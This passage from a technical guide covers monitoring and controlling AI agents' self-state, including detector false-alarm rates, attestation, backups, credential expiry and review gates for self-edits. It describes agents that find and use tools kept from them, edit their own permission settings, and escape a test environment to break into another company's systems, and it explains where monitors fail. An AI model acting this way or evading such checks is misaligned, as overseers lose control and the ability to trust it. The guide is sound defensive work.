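- **60 ordinary runs.** These came from 20 tasks, each repeated three times, and covered coding, research, system operations and general assistance. The agent wrote to its self-state in 32 runs and left it alone in 28.

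They then ran several kinds of detector on both sets. AIDE, a long-established file checker, compares hashes and other file details from before and after a run.

| Detector | What it looks for | Attack runs flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any change to a self-state file | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Operations that match rules about changing self-state | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
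| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of requests to the kernel | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Unusual links between processes and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| B2 | Writes of unusual size or timing for that kind of work | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| CART | Patterns in size and timing, learned from examples | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE flagged all 32 ordinary runs in which the agent wrote to its self-state and none of the other 28.

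B2 and CART raised far fewer false alarms, but they can only classify writes whose size the monitoring system measured, and 32 of the 55 attacks included no such writes. Of all 55 attacks, B2 caught 20 (36%) and CART caught 15 (27%). UNICORN's totals are smaller because it couldn't process the data from some of the runs.

Better records of who did what didn't solve the problem either. In all 21 successful attacks and all 21 clean runs of the same tasks, the records identified the file that changed and showed that the agent had changed it. This information is valuable for investigating an incident, but it can't be used to raise an alarm because it doesn't distinguish attacks from clean runs.

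The numbers come from one agent program and a small set of tasks, so other systems will have different rates, but the explanation applies more generally. When an agent is allowed to edit a file, a detector that checks neither the agent's assigned task nor the meaning of the new text has little evidence for judging whether an edit is legitimate.

### One real alarm in 565

The false alarms matter more when attacks are rare. As an illustration, suppose that one session in 1,000 is under attack and that AIDE performs as it did in the study. Out of 1,000 sessions:

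- The attacked session sets off an alarm with a probability of 52/55, which gives 0.95 real alarms on average.
- The 999 ordinary sessions set off 999 × 32/60 = 533 false alarms.

The team therefore gets about 534 alarms for 0.95 real ones, so about one alarm in 565 is real. A company that runs 50 sessions a day would get about 27 alarms daily. At five minutes each, someone would spend more than two hours a day checking them and find a real attack about once a month.

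The same calculation shows what the more selective detectors gain and lose:

| Detector | False alarms per 1,000 sessions | Share of alarms that are real | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 533 | 1 in 565 | 5% |
| B2 | 117 | 1 in 320 | 64% |
| CART | 50 | 1 in 184 | 73% |

CART reduces the work by about 90%, but it misses nearly three quarters of the attacks, and fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. The share it misses depends on the mix of attacks the researchers chose, which may not resemble what a company would face.

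The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. The 60 ordinary runs came from only 20 tasks, so Chen and colleagues estimate that AIDE's true false-alarm rate is between 33% and 73%. At the same attack rate, between about 1 in 780 and 1 in 350 alarms would be real.

The number of alarms depends heavily on the type of work. In 60 of the study's coding sessions, the agent changed an average of 0.15 self-state objects and never more than one, so only nine sessions changed anything. A check like AIDE would raise about 150 false alarms in 1,000 such sessions, and about one alarm in 160 would be real. In operations work, where agents often adjust their own configuration, the average was 2.09 objects per session, and almost every session could set off an alarm.

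The company avoids most of this because its March record includes a reference value for the permission settings but not for the memory file. The coding agent has no good reason to edit its permission settings, so any unapproved change to them deserves attention, and a hash check is well suited to finding one.

### Blocking writes and restoring files

If the operating system refuses every change to a file, the team doesn't need to work out which changes are harmful. Chen and colleagues tried five ways of protecting a memory file on Linux against six kinds of change. Two, based on ordinary read-only permissions, stopped only some kinds. The other three stopped all six, but they also refused an edit that the operator had approved, because the agent made it from the same account and in the same way as the other changes.

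The company needs a complete barrier around the permission settings on the coding server. If it had been in place at noon, the agent's edit would have failed, and the agent would have had to wait for consent. But the same barrier around the memory file would stop the agent from taking any notes.

Backups let the company accept writes and undo the bad ones later. The researchers stored one set of backups under the agent's own account and another under a protected account. Both sets restored the files after ordinary damage. When the attack also destroyed any backups it could reach, only the protected set survived. The protected backups also restored the exact original files after each of eight further attacks.

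Whoever restores a backup has to choose which one. On the coding server, last night's copy of the memory file doesn't contain the harmful noon note about the second repository, but it also lacks the useful notes the agent wrote this morning. A copy from 13:00 contains both. The longer a harmful note goes unnoticed, the more good notes the company loses by restoring a copy made before it. For coding work the loss may be small, since most of the coding sessions in the study changed no self-state.

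### Keeping the checker out of reach

The protected backups survived because the agent's account had no access to them. The approved hashes and the program that checks the files need the same protection. An add-on like soul-guardian, which keeps its approved copies in the agent's workspace by default, has to be moved out of the agent's reach.

Telling the agent to leave the files alone is not enough. To measure how much the Kepler software contributed to the scores, Wu gave six agents a version without its tools. The tools were still elsewhere on the disk, and all six agents found and used them, which invalidated the comparison. Wu concluded that he had relied on an instruction and the files' location when he needed a boundary that the operating system enforces.

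On the coding server, running the checker under its own account protects it from the agent, but not from someone who controls the kernel.

Keeping a checker out of the agent's reach also doesn't help it distinguish harmful changes from ordinary ones. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agent couldn't reach any of the detectors, but AIDE still flagged all 32 ordinary runs that wrote to self-state.

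### Measuring more often, and at the moment of use

More frequent checks find edits sooner. If an edit can happen at any time, a daily check finds it after 12 hours on average, and a check every ten minutes after five minutes. The prompt, tool list and permission settings are small files, so hashing them every minute takes almost no computing time. Hashing a hundred gigabytes of weights that often is impractical, but a hash tree lets the kernel check each block as a program reads it.

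According to *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, measuring a simple device often enough to catch brief changes could leave it too little time for its actual work. A method called RATA records changes instead. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) explains that extra hardware records the time whenever something modifies the program memory, and no software can alter that record. The device includes the recorded time in every report. If that time is later than the last authorised update, the verifier can tell that something changed, even if the program has since been restored. A second version needs no clock because the hardware stores the verifier's latest challenge (a fresh value like a nonce) instead of the time.

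An ordinary server has no such hardware for its files, but an IMA rule that measures the settings when a program reads them has a similar effect. Once a program has read an altered version, the hash of that version stays in the log until the next restart, whatever happens to the file. In the example, the 02:00 check would have failed if it had included the IMA log, because the log still held the hash of the settings loaded at 18:00.

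The gap between check and use closes completely only if both involve the same copy. The agent program can read the settings into memory once, hash those bytes, compare the result with the signed record, and then apply the same bytes. If it hashes the file and then opens it again to load it, the file can change in between. Rashidi suggests checking files and tools again immediately before use, a common defence. An early attempt at such defences for agents combined reworded prompts, monitoring for changes, and tools that check and act in one step. In a test on 66 tasks, it reduced the share of runs with a check-to-use flaw only from 12% to 8%.

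A person's approval, like a hash, can go out of date. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ties each approval to the facts it was based on. If one of those facts changes, the approval lapses, and the system checks again just before the action. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, 15 approvals became invalid after they were given. The system stopped 14 of the affected actions and compensated for the other, which had already taken effect. The paper compares this system only with one that deliberately never rechecked, so the result demonstrates the rule but doesn't show that it is better than other ways of rechecking. On the coding server, a manager's approval to merge a change would lapse if the agent edited the change afterwards.

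### A separate step for approving edits

None of this helps with edits that the agent should be able to make after review. Chen and colleagues propose making updates to self-state a separate decision. A trusted program could make the change on the agent's behalf, or the agent could be allowed to make updates only during a set phase. They did not build or test either option.

On the coding server, the agent could write a proposed change to its own folder. A program running under a different account would show a person the old and new text. If the person approved the change, the program would update the file and send the new hash to the security team to sign. The agent never needs write access to the real file, so the complete barrier can stay in place.

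Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Ouroboros*, describe an agent that rewrites its own program through a step like this:

1. The agent prepares a change, and the system runs some fixed checks on it.
2. The system takes a fingerprint of the exact change.
3. Several language models review it.
4. The system takes the fingerprint again and cancels the update if anything changed during the review.

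The second fingerprint closes the check-to-use gap within the review. Any later edit cancels the review, so the agent can't get a harmless version approved and then add to it. The agent also can't rewrite the program that starts it, the spending limit or the emergency stop.

One copy of Ouroboros ran for 161 days and made 1,085 changes to itself, or nearly seven a day. The reviewers had recently been blocking 63.5% of attempted changes, but they are language models too, and Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that they can have the same blind spots as the agent. A human reviewer has different blind spots, but may start approving changes without reading them if seven arrive every day.

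An approval should also cover only the version that somebody reviewed, but for the skills that many agents install, it often covers much more. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that one approval can give a skill lasting permission to read and write files, download code and open network connections. In December 2025, security researchers used this kind of permission to run ransomware through a skill that a user had approved.

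### Testing an edit before keeping it

A reviewer who reads a change can still misjudge its effects, so *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar et al., 2026) tested changes by replaying old tasks. When the agent did badly at something, it wrote itself a new rule. An outside program then replayed up to three failed tasks and up to two sessions with results worth protecting, with the new rule in force. It kept the rule only if at least one failed task improved by 0.05 or more on a scale from 0 to 1 and no measured score on any of the tasks fell by that much.

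The program rejected 383 rules after such replays. Of these, 211 (55%) had fixed the problem that prompted them but made something else worse. An agent that checked only whether a rule fixed the immediate problem would have kept all 211. These agents weren't under attack, so even well-meant edits can do a lot of damage.

The company could use its canary probes this way, running them with a proposed prompt before anyone approves it. However, the replay can only detect harm in the tasks it includes, and Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent isn't trying to defeat the test. If no suitable old task is available, their system monitors the next three sessions instead, which provides weaker evidence and doesn't check for damage elsewhere.

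### Credentials that lapse when the configuration changes

An alarm at 12:30 is little use if nobody reads it until 18:00. If access to the code repository depends on the agent's configuration, the repository can respond without waiting for a person.

According to *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, editing an agent's system prompt leaves its key and certificate unchanged, so the altered agent still passes every identity check based on ordinary credentials. In ATI's design, the agent's own organisation writes the approved model, tool list and prompt hash into the agent's identity token. Each request must include a signed report of what the agent is currently running, which the receiver compares with the token.

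Zhou's design puts the hash in the agent's certificate and cancels the agent's credentials when its tools or permissions change. An agent certified to write code and run tests would lose its access if it gained a web browser. The basic check takes about 97 microseconds, so the repository could run it on every request.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, list other events that should end an agent's access, including a new model or prompt, the removal of a tool, a leaked credential and the completion of the task. They also recommend requiring new approval when an agent gains a tool or a tool's description changes, because either can widen what the agent can do without changing its program. They suggest distinguishing suspended agents from retired ones, so that the company can stop an agent immediately and keep its records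 while someone investigates. The survey *Always-On Agents* found almost no work on making a credential expire when the authority behind it ends.

On the coding server, the repository could issue credentials that last 15 minutes and renew them only if the settings on the disk still match the signed record. After the edit at noon, the agent would lose access by 12:15, almost six hours before the restart. A program outside the agent's control has to measure the settings, because an altered agent could report the old hash. When the team approves an edit, it must sign the new hash before the file changes, or the update will lock the agent out.

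The note in the memory file would not affect these credentials, because they depend only on the settings. Surapani and colleagues do list poisoned memory as a reason to end access, but someone has to detect the poisoning first, and the detectors in Chen and colleagues' study could rarely distinguish poisoned notes from ordinary ones.

The company can instead limit the damage a bad note can cause. If a separate program enforces the permission settings and the agent can't write to them, its attempt to change the second repository will fail even if its notes list both repositories as editable. The agent could still follow a bad instruction within the first repository, such as one to skip the tests, so the company has to rely on code review there.

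## Running the checks in a deployment

The company now has a signed record, a verifier, canary probes and short-lived credentials for the code repository. It still has to decide the order of the checks and what happens when one fails.

### From a locked server to a working agent

Suppose the coding server restarts on a Monday morning in June. Its programs, weights and settings are on an encrypted disk, and a key service run by the security team holds the disk key. The work goes in this order:

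1. The verifier requests a quote and checks the firmware, bootloader and kernel.
2. If they match the record, the key service releases the disk key.
3. The programs start, and IMA measures them along with the weights and settings. The verifier requests a second quote with the IMA log and checks these files too.
4. A test program runs a short canary check. The agent can reach a practice repository but not the real one.
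5. The real repository issues credentials, and staff can send the agent tasks.
6. The verifier keeps checking while the server runs, and the repository renews the credentials only after a pass.

The server needs two quotes because nothing can measure the files on the disk until the kernel unlocks it. If the company seals the disk key to the TPM instead, the TPM handles the first two steps.

Attestation comes before the key release because a doctored kernel with the disk key could copy the weights, and nobody could undo that. The canary check has to come after the release, since the model can't answer without its weights. If the canary check fails, little harm has been done, because the agent has no task yet and can't reach the company's code. This check should take only a few minutes. Slower probes can run later on their own schedule.

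Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, add rules for the last two steps. A machine that restarts has to pass every check again. Credentials should last no more than two or three times the interval between checks. With their default interval of 60 seconds, that means two or three minutes, so the 15-minute credentials suggested in the previous section would be too long. An agent that failed a check could keep working for most of those 15 minutes, unless the repository can cancel credentials early. They also want the verifier to run extra checks on request, for example after news of an attack.

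### What each failure stops

| What fails | Immediate response | Next step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up quote | Refuse the disk key | Look for an unrecorded update, and reinstall if there wasn't one | Security team |
| No answer, or an old nonce | Refuse, then ask once more | Treat a second failure like a wrong quote | Administrator on duty |
| A program or the weights, before step 5 | Withhold repository credentials | Restore the approved files and start again | Security team |
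| Canary check, though every hash matches | Keep staff and real code away from the agent | Repeat the check, then investigate drivers, hardware and unmeasured settings | The team that runs the agent |
| Permission settings on a running server | Cancel the agent's credentials | Save the evidence, restore the file, restart the agent program and review the agent's recent work | Security team |
| Kernel or a program on a running server | Isolate the server from the network | Save the evidence, investigate and reinstall | Head of security |

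Software should carry out the immediate response, and people should decide when the server may return to service. Whoever installed an unrecorded update can explain it, but someone else should approve the return, since the installer may rush the decision out of embarrassment.

If a canary check fails but every hash matches, restoring files won't help, because the saved copies are identical to the files already there. Restoring them can also destroy evidence. The IMA log and the PCR values disappear when the server restarts, so the team should save them, along with a copy of the disk, before repairing anything.

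Spina and colleagues recommend reinstalling any machine that fails a check from scratch and never repairing it in place. The replacement has to pass every check, and it doesn't inherit the old machine's access. That is sensible if the kernel or a program has changed, since either could have altered anything else on the server. It seems excessive for one edited settings file if the kernel and all the programs still pass.

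Sooner or later, a failed check will hold up urgent work and someone will want to skip the check. The company should write a rule for such exceptions in advance. The rule might require two people to approve each exception, limit it to one server and end it automatically after a few hours.

### Updates in the right order

Ordinary updates will probably cause most of the failures. The team can avoid them by recording each update before any working server installs it:

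1. Install the update on a spare machine, restart it and save the new measurements.
2. Run the canary probes there. If the answers differ, find out why before recording new ones.
3. Sign the new reference values and add them to the verifier's list, next to the old ones.
4. Update one server and let it go through all the checks.
5. Update the others.
6. Remove the old values from the list.

The last step is easy to forget because everything works without it. As with signed baselines, an expiry date on the old values limits how long an attacker would be able to roll back to the old kernel.

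The chip that serves as the root of trust also has firmware that needs updates. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* recommends that the certificate for the chip's signing key identify both the chip and any changeable firmware on it. If someone finds a serious flaw in that firmware, verifiers can tell patched chips from vulnerable ones.

### Two hundred and sixty held machines

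A company with one server can investigate every failure. Suppose instead that it has 1,000 machines, that each restarts once a week, and that 0.5% of restarts fail because somebody installed an update without recording it. The 0.5% is an assumption, but it shows the scale:

1,000 × 52 × 0.005 = 260 held machines a year, or five a week.

If each machine stays out of use for four hours, the company loses only 1,040 of its 8.76 million machine-hours, or about 0.01%. The demand on staff is larger. At an hour each, the investigations would take one person six and a half weeks. If one real attack also occurs that year, it accounts for 1 of 261 failures. Someone who has traced a hundred failures to forgotten updates will expect the next one to have the same cause, and may return the machine to service without investigating.

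These failures also tend to come in groups. If the company sends one unrecorded kernel update to the whole fleet, every machine will fail at its next restart, about 143 a day for a week. If it updates ten machines first, it discovers the missing record after ten failures.

Frequent rechecks need a far lower error rate. Checking 1,000 machines once a minute means about 526 million checks a year. If one check in a million failed by mistake, there would be about 526 false failures a year, twice as many as from the restarts.

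Spina and colleagues also propose that a machine lose its access if it sends no evidence for two intervals, which is two minutes by default. A network fault of that length could cut off the whole fleet, and a company that reinstalled failed machines automatically would then reinstall all 1,000. Spina and colleagues do ask for human control over automatic recovery, depending on how severe the failure is. A simple safeguard is to pause automatic reinstallation if more than a few machines fail at once, while still withholding their credentials.

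### Harmless changes that test the checks

A check can stop working without anyone noticing. For example, an administrator may exempt a folder from measurement, or alarms may go to the address of someone who has left the company. In both cases the team sees no failures, just as it would if nothing were wrong. It can find out which is true by making harmless changes on purpose:

| Deliberate change | What should detect it | What should happen |
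|---|---|---|
| Start a kernel that the team has retired | Start-up quote | The key service refuses the disk key |
| Send yesterday's quote again | Nonce | The key service refuses the disk key |
| Add a space to the system prompt | Hash of the prompt | The repository refuses credentials |
| Put an empty extra file in the model folder | List of file names | The repository refuses credentials |
| Load a quantized copy of the weights, with its hash on a test list | Canary check | Nobody can send the agent tasks |
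| Stop the program that sends evidence | Deadline for an answer | The credentials expire |
| Switch off the verifier | Nothing, because nothing is judging the evidence | The credentials expire |

The quantized copy needs its own entry on a test list, or the hash check will stop the server before the canary check runs. The team should use a spare machine and a separate verifier for that test, so the extra entry never reaches the real list.

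Each test should end with someone trying to open the repository with the agent's account and being refused, because an alarm on the verifier's screen shows only that the verifier noticed the change. The team should also restart an unchanged server and install a properly recorded update. Both should pass. These two tests are needed because a verifier that rejected everything would do well on all seven tests in the table.

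Most of these tests can run automatically every week. A few should come without warning to the people who handle alarms, because their response needs testing as well. A year of good results is weaker evidence than it may seem. A team that mishandles 14% of alarms still has about a 5% chance of handling 20 in a row correctly:

0.86^20 = 0.05

Somebody outside that team should know about each test, be able to stop it, and confirm afterwards that the change is gone.

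### Private Cloud Compute

Apple runs one of the most complete deployments of these ideas. Its Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published when the company announced the service in 2024, a request goes through these steps:

1. The device asks for servers that are ready to work, and a load balancer suggests a few.
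2. The device checks each server's certificate and compares its attested measurements with a public log of software releases.
3. The device encrypts the request so that only the servers that pass can read it.

The user's device is both verifier and relying party, so if verification fails, the data never leaves the device. The load balancer never has a key that can decrypt the request.

The public log takes the place of the security team's private record. Apple can add a release to it but can't remove one without detection. If Apple wanted to run special software to spy on one user, it would have to list that software publicly, or the user's device wouldn't send anything. Apple also publishes the software itself so that outside researchers can inspect it, but allows up to 90 days after the log entry to do so. A harmful release could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders could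 examine it.

Apple narrows the check-to-use gap by stopping servers from loading any new code after they start. It also left out remote shells, which administrators use to log in to a distant machine. Apple argues that such emergency access is extremely hard to limit while someone is using it. The servers delete a user's data after answering, and each restart discards the encryption key for anything left on the disk.

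The coding server can't copy all of this, because its agent has to write and run new scripts and its memory file has to last from one task to the next. Apple's original design avoids the problem of self-state largely because it keeps nothing from one request to the next.

Apple also prepared for attackers who can physically open a server. It takes detailed images of the components before sealing each machine, and an outside observer monitors the checks when machines arrive at the datacentre. Only a few servers can read each request, and a relay run by another company hides the user's internet address. Someone who broke into one server would get a small share of the requests and couldn't choose which users they came from.

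### Apple software on Google's machines

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's datacentres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes machines with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's own security chip, Titan. Apple doesn't control the building or make the hardware there, so it added two protections.

One safeguard is an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. Attackers who extracted a signing key from their own server, as in the hardware attacks described earlier, would also have to get that server onto the ledger. The other safeguard requires components that could leak user data if compromised to have attestation based on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Breaking one vendor's chip should therefore not be enough to forge the attestation.

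Apple also has to trust the host's firmware and operating system, so it checks them too, whereas an ordinary confidential virtual machine is designed to be safe even if the host can't be trusted. Converge Digest likewise reports that attestation covers both the virtual machines and their hosts. Checking the hosts means keeping many more measurements up to date, but it gives some protection if the isolation between host and virtual machine fails.

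The announcement describes the finished design. Apple said in June that the service would phase in its full set of protections over a summer preview, so the announcement alone doesn't show which protections were working on a particular day.

### A commercial service and an outside review

Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service in which business customers send prompts to a model inside a confidential virtual machine. The customer's program checks an attestation result before it sends any data, and does not connect if the result shows the wrong software. Cohere says the customer doesn't have to trust Cohere or the cloud provider.

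The customer does have to trust Intel, whose online service decides whether the evidence is good. If the virtual machine runs on an Intel processor, Intel is judging evidence from its own chip. Intel offers a way to verify the online service too. Some low-level firmware is closed, so outsiders can't read its code, though attestation can confirm that it is a known version. The operator can also switch off its own service at any time, and attestation can't prevent that.

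Few customers can examine such a system themselves. Google paid for an outside review of Private AI Compute, its service for private requests from phones. The security firm NCC Group (2025) lists at least 85 person-days of work, including 20 on the code for attestation and encryption between parts of the service. Attestation can then show whether a server still runs a version the reviewers saw.

### MITRE's framework for continuous attestation

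The rules from Spina and colleagues belong to a draft that MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation, published for comment in July 2026. It covers machines that run in trusted execution environments, and it sorts the evidence into three layers:

| Layer | What it covers | Possible results | Who sets the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Processor, GPU and firmware | Pass or fail | Chip maker and hosting company |
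| Image | Kernel, programs, model and settings | Pass or fail | Platform vendor for the kernel and monitoring tools, application operator for the rest |
| Runtime | Kernel memory, running programs and network connections | Pass, alert or fail | Application operator |

If any layer fails, the overall result is a failure, and nobody can adjust that rule. An alert notifies the operator but leaves the machine's access in place. Alerts are meant for behaviour that is unusual but not clearly wrong, such as an unfamiliar network connection, while the operator is still learning what is normal. A coding agent that writes new scripts every day would probably set off many alerts.

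The platform vendor's reference values for the kernel take priority over the operator's, so a dishonest administrator at the company that rents the machine can't approve a doctored kernel.

The draft puts the verifier inside the protected machine or right next to it, whereas the running example uses a separate machine. The verifier sends out only a signed result, which keeps the detailed evidence private and avoids sending gigabytes of kernel memory over the network every minute. However, a wrongly configured verifier could issue false passes with valid signatures, so Spina and colleagues recommend measuring the verifier's own policy as well.

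For AI systems, the draft calls for hashes of system prompts and safety filters. Unlike the March record, it relies on encryption to detect changes to the weights when the machine decrypts the file, which avoids hashing a hundred gigabytes at start-up. It covers tests of the model's behaviour in much less detail. An operator may feed in results from outside tools that watch for drifting answers, but the draft doesn't yet define what that evidence should look like, so a company that wants canary checks has to design them itself.

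Spina and colleagues acknowledge that the runtime layer won't detect an attacker who stays within a program's normal behaviour, or one who changes a value in memory that marks a user as an administrator. Harmful instructions in a prompt are outside its scope.

So far this is a specification, with no figures for how many attacks the checks would catch or how often they would fail by mistake. In July the final version and an open-source implementation were still to come. Two of the organisations behind it also sell related products. One of them, Invary, offers in *Continuous Remote Attestation for the AI Era* to show customers how its product carries out the runtime layer. Its chief executive, Rogers (2026), argues in *MITRE's New Continuous Remote Attestation Framework for the AI Era* that checks at start-up are no longer enough. Researchers with no such product had made the same point about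 the check-to-use gap years earlier, so the argument doesn't depend on Invary. It also doesn't show that a particular product closes the gap, and a buyer should ask for test results from someone who doesn't sell the product.

### TRACE, a format for the evidence

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a specification for a record that an AI agent's operator can show to other organisations. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing software, developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and a research institute in Abu Dhabi. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source projects, announced on 25 August 2026 that it would take over the specification.

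A sample record in *TRACE v0.1* (2026) contains:

- the model's name and a hash of its weights
- the processor's measurement of the protected machine
- a hash of the policy and whether the system enforced it
- the sensitivity of the data
- a hash of the list of tool calls, and the number of calls
- the verifier's result and a link to an entry in a public log

All of this goes into one signed file, which anyone with the right public keys can check without contacting the issuer. The sample shows that the agent made three tool calls, but not what they were. To learn that, a customer needs the full list, and can use the hash to confirm that nobody has edited it. The list's reliability still depends on the software that wrote it.

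The model in the sample is Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights Anthropic doesn't publish. A company that uses it over the internet can't hash the weights, so whoever runs the model would have to supply that part of the record. The company could fill in every field for the coding server, which stores its own weights.

Version 0.1 of the package is a developer preview, and later versions may be incompatible with it. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in the first ten weeks. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated systems often download the same package many times, and a developer who tries it once counts as much as a company that depends on it. The organisation of the work was also unsettled in August. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) first reported that the industry coalition CoSAI would host the technical group, then corrected its article after learning that the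 announcements no longer mentioned CoSAI.

Several of TRACE's backers have a commercial interest in the format because they sell the kind of hardware or software that a TRACE record needs. OPAQUE (2026) promoted the format by pointing to an incident in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A record of the controls in force might have helped the investigators, but it wouldn't have stopped the models. OPAQUE's chief executive also says that companies can prove what their agents "actually did", but this is true only of actions that the measured software records. Mboizi (2026) points out in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that the evidence doesn't show that a model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful.

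### Laws and official guidance

Neither MITRE's framework nor TRACE legally requires a company to attest an AI system. Their supporters present attestation as a way to meet existing security rules. An annex to MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) matches attestation evidence to several of these rules. They include NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal information systems must follow, and CMMC, whose second level has 110 requirements for US defence contractors that handle sensitive information. The annex also lists HIPAA, which covers health data, PCI DSS, which covers payment cards, and SOC 2, a standard for auditing service companies.

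According to the annex, these matches are illustrative. They show where attestation could serve as evidence, for example that a server runs only approved software. A company may be able to give an auditor other evidence for the same control. Spina and colleagues stress that the method is not a certification. It also leaves out staff training, incident response plans and other things a machine can't measure.

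RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide to AI security, treats attestation as optional too, listing products that a company could use. It also uses the word more broadly, for assurances about a model's performance or fairness and for documents that support yearly reviews and reports to regulators. The broader usage can mislead a company that finds the word in a contract or regulation, because the text may only require a manager's signed statement.

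None of these documents settles whether a particular country's AI laws require hardware attestation. A company has to check the rules for its own country and industry, including how they define the term.

### Questions for a supplier

A supplier may describe its AI service as "attested" or "verifiable" when it has checked only the processor. Five questions bring out the difference:

| Question | A strong answer | A weak answer |
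|---|---|---|
| What do you measure? | Firmware, kernel, programs, weights, system prompt and permission settings | The secure environment |
| When do you measure it? | At start-up, when a program opens a file, and every few minutes | When we installed the system |
| Whose reference values do you use? | Values in a public log, or ones your auditor has signed | Our own, which we can change at any time |
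| Who judges the evidence? | A program that you run | Our dashboard |
| What does a failure stop? | Your program sends no data | Our staff receive an email |

A customer can also ask for a demonstration. The supplier adds one harmless word to the system prompt on a test server, and the customer's program tries to connect. If it still connects, either nobody measures the prompt or a failed check doesn't block the connection.
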